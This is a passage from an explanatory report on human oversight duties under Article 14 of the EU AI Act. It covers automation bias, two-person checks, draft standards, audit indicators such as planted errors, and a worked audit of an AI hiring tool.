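| Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | Provider | Both | A warning appeared on the screen |
| Provide ways to override and stop the system | Provider | Design | Each use, and how long a stop took |
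| Ensure two separate checks of a biometric match | Provider and deployer | Both | Who confirmed the match, and when |
| Assign competent overseers with authority | Deployer | People | Training dates and access rights |
| Monitor the system and report risks | Deployer | People | Alerts, reports and suspensions |

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If an applicant complains after nine months, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the logs. The duty covers only logs that the AI system generates and the deployer controls, and these might include every recommendation but not which files the reviewer opened.

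Even a complete log can't record some of the attention Article 14 is meant to secure. Baum and Laux point out that an overseer who watches carefully and rightly doesn't intervene leaves the system's output unchanged, even though she would have stopped a bad one.

### How much a second reviewer adds

The two-person check is the easiest of these duties to audit. Article 12 of the Act requires remote identification systems to log who verified each match, and an auditor can test whether the second reviewer could see the first reviewer's answer. It is harder to tell how much protection the second reviewer adds.

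Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses an older result from software engineering to explain why two checks often fail together. Although he writes about software, the arithmetic also applies to two people comparing faces:

chance that both err = product of their average error rates + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both reviewers. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in 4% of these cases. But some strangers look alike to everyone. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of the easy half of false matches and 35% of the hard half, and their mistakes are unrelated within each half. Each still averages 20%, but both are wrong in (0.05² + 0.35²) ÷ 2 = 6.25% of cases. If the second reviewer copies the first, both are wrong in 20%.

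Adding a second overseer can also make the first less careful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a hiring case with two designated overseers and identifies a risk that neither would feel responsible.

The rule also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, although a wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. In criminal investigations, Article 26 still bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a system that identifies people from earlier recordings.

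### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

Companies don't have to meet these duties yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them but left the text of Article 14 unchanged. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices.

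Companies will look to technical standards for details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says harmonised standards turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing these standards.

The standard on human oversight, Part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, invited comments on it from 7 August to 7 October 2026. It has one section on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Both fit on a single page, so they can hardly prescribe an experiment in detail. Other sections cover how quickly an overseer must react, what to do if real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and how to keep the two reviewers of a biometric match independent. CEN-CENELEC published a draft of Part 1, on logging, in May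 2026.

CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure for AI standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the response to a draft is positive, they can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, a psychologist's objection to its test for automation bias might not lead to a change until the second edition.

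A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. It is meant for organisations of all types but isn't one of the European standards the Commission requested. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers companies an interim guideline on Article 14.

### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but doesn't require overseers to be free of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and warn that providers may think a notice in the manual is enough. They reject that reading because the Act requires effective oversight, and a provider that never checks whether its warning worked can't know whether oversight is effective.

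Courts already judge states of mind, such as intent in criminal law, so they may also be able to judge whether an overseer was aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that if automation bias occurs, it could be evidence that the company failed to make its overseers aware of it.

That would be weak evidence, because a person can know about a bias and still have it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all been trained to question AI answers, yet errors in the advice still misled them.

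It is also hard to prove that automation bias occurred. One wrong approval could be due to the bias, tiredness or ignorance, so Laux and Ruschemeier think a single decision will rarely be enough to prove it. An experiment that recreated the working conditions could provide more evidence, but would usually cost too much for one lawsuit. They expect courts to rely on expert psychologists, who could examine the training materials and look for suspicious timestamps.

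The Act also places the explicit duty on the provider, which has less control over the problem than the deployer. The provider can change the screen and the instructions, but the deployer sets the overseer's workload, training and targets. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that a deployer's duty to choose competent overseers should include making them aware of the bias.

A provider may treat a system on the Annex III list as exempt from Article 14 if it decides for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for example because the system only supports a human assessment. This leaves a gap, because automation bias can lead people to follow a system that was only supposed to support them. The exemption isn't available for systems that profile people, which should include most tools that rank job applicants.

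A narrow focus on automation bias could also lead overseers to reject sound outputs, for example if a provider worried about fines attached a warning to every output. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, which would cover both excessive trust and excessive distrust and allow the tests to improve without a new law.

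### Checklists and experiments

A checklist turns Article 14 into yes-or-no questions. Langer and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on compliance testing, give examples such as whether someone has told the overseer about over-trust, whether she has had enough training, and whether there is a stop button. These questions are easy to answer, but all the answers could be yes even if the overseer approves everything without reading it.

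The alternative is to test real overseers. They would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed errors, intervened when necessary and correctly overrode bad decisions. Researchers could also compare two screen designs or work schedules to see which helps more.

Such experiments need people trained in psychology or a related field, and one study is seldom enough. Results may not carry over between workplaces, because monitoring a vehicle requires hours of vigilance, while reviewing job applications requires ethical judgment. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the test, although a software update or a new overseer could invalidate the old result.

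Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. But empty oversight can get a clear pass on the checklist. It would be safer to choose some companies for experiments at random and others because their logs look odd, for example if the overseers almost never object.

Having no clear standards is risky too. Langer and colleagues warn that almost any arrangement could then count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best available option. Small companies without a compliance department might avoid useful systems because they can't tell what the law requires.

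The EDPS report on human oversight lists mistaken assumptions that organisations make about overseers and automated systems, and several of its examples would have scored well on a checklist.

| Mistaken assumption | What happened | What a checklist might have recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseers are free to override | Advisers in Polish job centres could change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some managers discouraged or forbade it | Overseers have the authority to override |
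| Explanations help overseers | Among 220 clinicians, wrong advice with simple explanations led to less accurate choices of treatment | The system explains its outputs |
| Overseers share the aims of oversight | Australian welfare staff sent out automated debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume | A person is responsible for each notice |
| Overseers make up for a poor system | Many cancer doctors lacked the time or information to challenge unsafe recommendations from IBM's Watson | A specialist makes the final decision |

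In Poland and Australia, better training in spotting errors wouldn't have solved the problem, because the overseers' employers discouraged them from acting on what they saw. An auditor would have to ask what happened to the last person who overruled the system, and whether the staff had targets for speed or volume.

### Indicators that a company can collect as it works

Between a checklist and a full experiment, there are measures that a company can collect during normal work. Ghanem proposes a set of them for people who review the work of AI in software security. Most would suit other kinds of oversight:

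- the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and how it changes over time
- how well reviewers do the task without the machine
- the median review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue
- how often reviewers record a judgment before seeing the machine's answer, and how often the two disagree
- the override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate
- how long it takes to stop the system in a drill.

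Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". As with the insurance doctors, that conclusion is fair only once the reviewer has seen enough outputs to have encountered several errors.

He also offers a way to check the planted errors themselves. It compares how often a reviewer misses the system's own errors with how often she misses errors that someone else planted:

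ρ = miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ miss rate on planted errors

If ρ is close to 1, the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones. If ρ is well above 1, the test overstates how well the reviewer catches real errors. This may be because the planted errors are too easy, or because the reviewer finds the system's mistakes persuasive for the same reasons the system made them.

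Gaube and colleagues set a more demanding standard, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This comes closest to the aim in Article 14. But measuring it directly would require comparing the same system with and without an overseer, and serious harm is often too rare to count, so the hit rate is the best substitute for most audits.

### Auditing a hiring tool

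Suppose a retailer uses an AI tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. One of two recruiters must confirm or overrule each recommendation. In six months, the tool recommended rejecting 8,000 applicants, and the recruiters overruled 40 of those recommendations. An auditor asks for evidence that this oversight is real.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
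| An organisation chart | The retailer gave two people the job | Whether they do it |
| Training certificates | They took a course on the tool and on automation bias | Whether it changed their decisions |
| A demonstration of the override button | They can overrule the tool | Whether their manager lets them |
| A log of opened files and review times | Which applications they can't have read | Whether they read the others |
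| 40 overrides with specific reasons | Someone, or an AI assistant, examined those applications | What happened with the other 7,960 |
| Results of planted errors | How many known errors they catch | Whether the tool's own errors are as easy to spot |
| A blind second review of a sample | Roughly how often the tool is wrong | Why the recruiters missed its errors |

A checklist might cover only the first three rows and whether the log exists, in which case the retailer would pass. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart "is not an oversight control". IAPP would ask for a named reviewer, the limits of her authority, the events that should make her intervene, how she should report problems, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. That list is better, but it still omits how many errors the reviewer catches.

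The last row of the table lets us estimate that. Two outside recruiters review a random sample of 200 of the 8,000 recommended rejections without seeing what the tool or the retailer's recruiters decided. They find ten applicants who met every published requirement but whom the tool had recommended rejecting, for example because it hadn't recognised a foreign diploma. That is an error rate of 5%, or about 400 of the 8,000 recommendations. Even if all 40 overrides were correct, the retailer's recruiters caught only about 10% of the errors. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could be as low as 2.4%, but the retailer's recruiters would still have caught no more than about 21% of the errors.

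Suppose the retailer had also planted 50 fictional applications with similar errors, and its recruiters had caught 40. They missed 20% of the planted errors but at least 79% of the real ones, so ρ is about 4 or more. The planted test alone would have made the oversight look good. Perhaps the fictional applications looked slightly different from real ones, or the errors in them were more obvious.

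This doesn't prove that the recruiters weren't paying attention, since they may not know which foreign diplomas are equivalent. The auditor could give them some of the missed applications again, without the tool's recommendation. If they now accept the diplomas, they know which are equivalent, and the problem is probably haste, deference to the tool or pressure to reject people. If they don't, they need training or a list of recognised diplomas.

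Unfairness is harder to test for than a misread diploma. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a provider whose own rule requires each group's interview rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the shortlist fails. But seven interviews can't be split more evenly between the two groups, so every shortlist of seven would fail.

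The recruiters have to follow EU non-discrimination law, not the provider's rule. That law relies more on context than on fixed ratios, so the auditor may have no agreed list of errors from which to calculate a hit rate.

A retailer's recruiters may also pay attention and still fail to protect applicants from unfairness. The EDPS describes field experiments by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Those who received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias were no more likely to follow them than those who received recommendations from one that wasn't. The participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

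### Limits on monitoring the overseers

The AI Act limits how the retailer could use a camera to check whether its recruiters are concentrating, because Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

Under the Act, physical states such as fatigue are not emotions. An employer may therefore use AI to detect that a driver is sleepy without breaking this ban, but usually may not use it to detect that a recruiter is unhappy. Langer and colleagues doubt that the line is so clear, since fatigue can be a symptom of depression as well as a result of lack of sleep.

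The Act doesn't list attention among its examples of emotions or physical states. The ban probably doesn't cover a tool that only records where a recruiter's eyes point, but it probably does cover one that infers from her face that she is bored.

A system that the ban doesn't cover must still comply with data protection law, which requires employers to have a legal basis and to collect no more data than they need. Stricter rules apply to fingerprints and face scans that identify a person, and to health data. A fatigue record can become health data if it points to an illness, as it did for the tram drivers in Croydon with sleep apnoea. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because employees can't easily refuse them.

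AI systems that evaluate workers' performance or behaviour are also on the Act's high-risk list. If the retailer bought an AI tool to score its recruiters' attention, that tool would generally need a human overseer too, and someone would have to show that that overseer was paying attention. Article 26 would require the retailer to inform the recruiters and their representatives before using the tool.

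Planted tests can still work when employees know about them, as they do at airports. The retailer could tell employees in advance that some applications are fictional, who will see the results, and whether a low score can lead to discipline.

Gaube and colleagues warn that companies can make individual overseers scapegoats for failures. If a manager gives a recruiter 2,000 applications a day, she has less than 15 seconds for each, so a log that shows her spending ten seconds on each may reflect her workload rather than carelessness. An auditor should therefore ask for the workload together with the review times.

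Employers lose little by leaving out the camera, since gaze was an unreliable guide in the experiment with programmers. A blind second review measures whether the oversight catches errors, and it needs no data about anyone's face or body. The retailer could give each recruiter her own results and show the auditor only the combined figures, although the auditor can then miss one careless recruiter.
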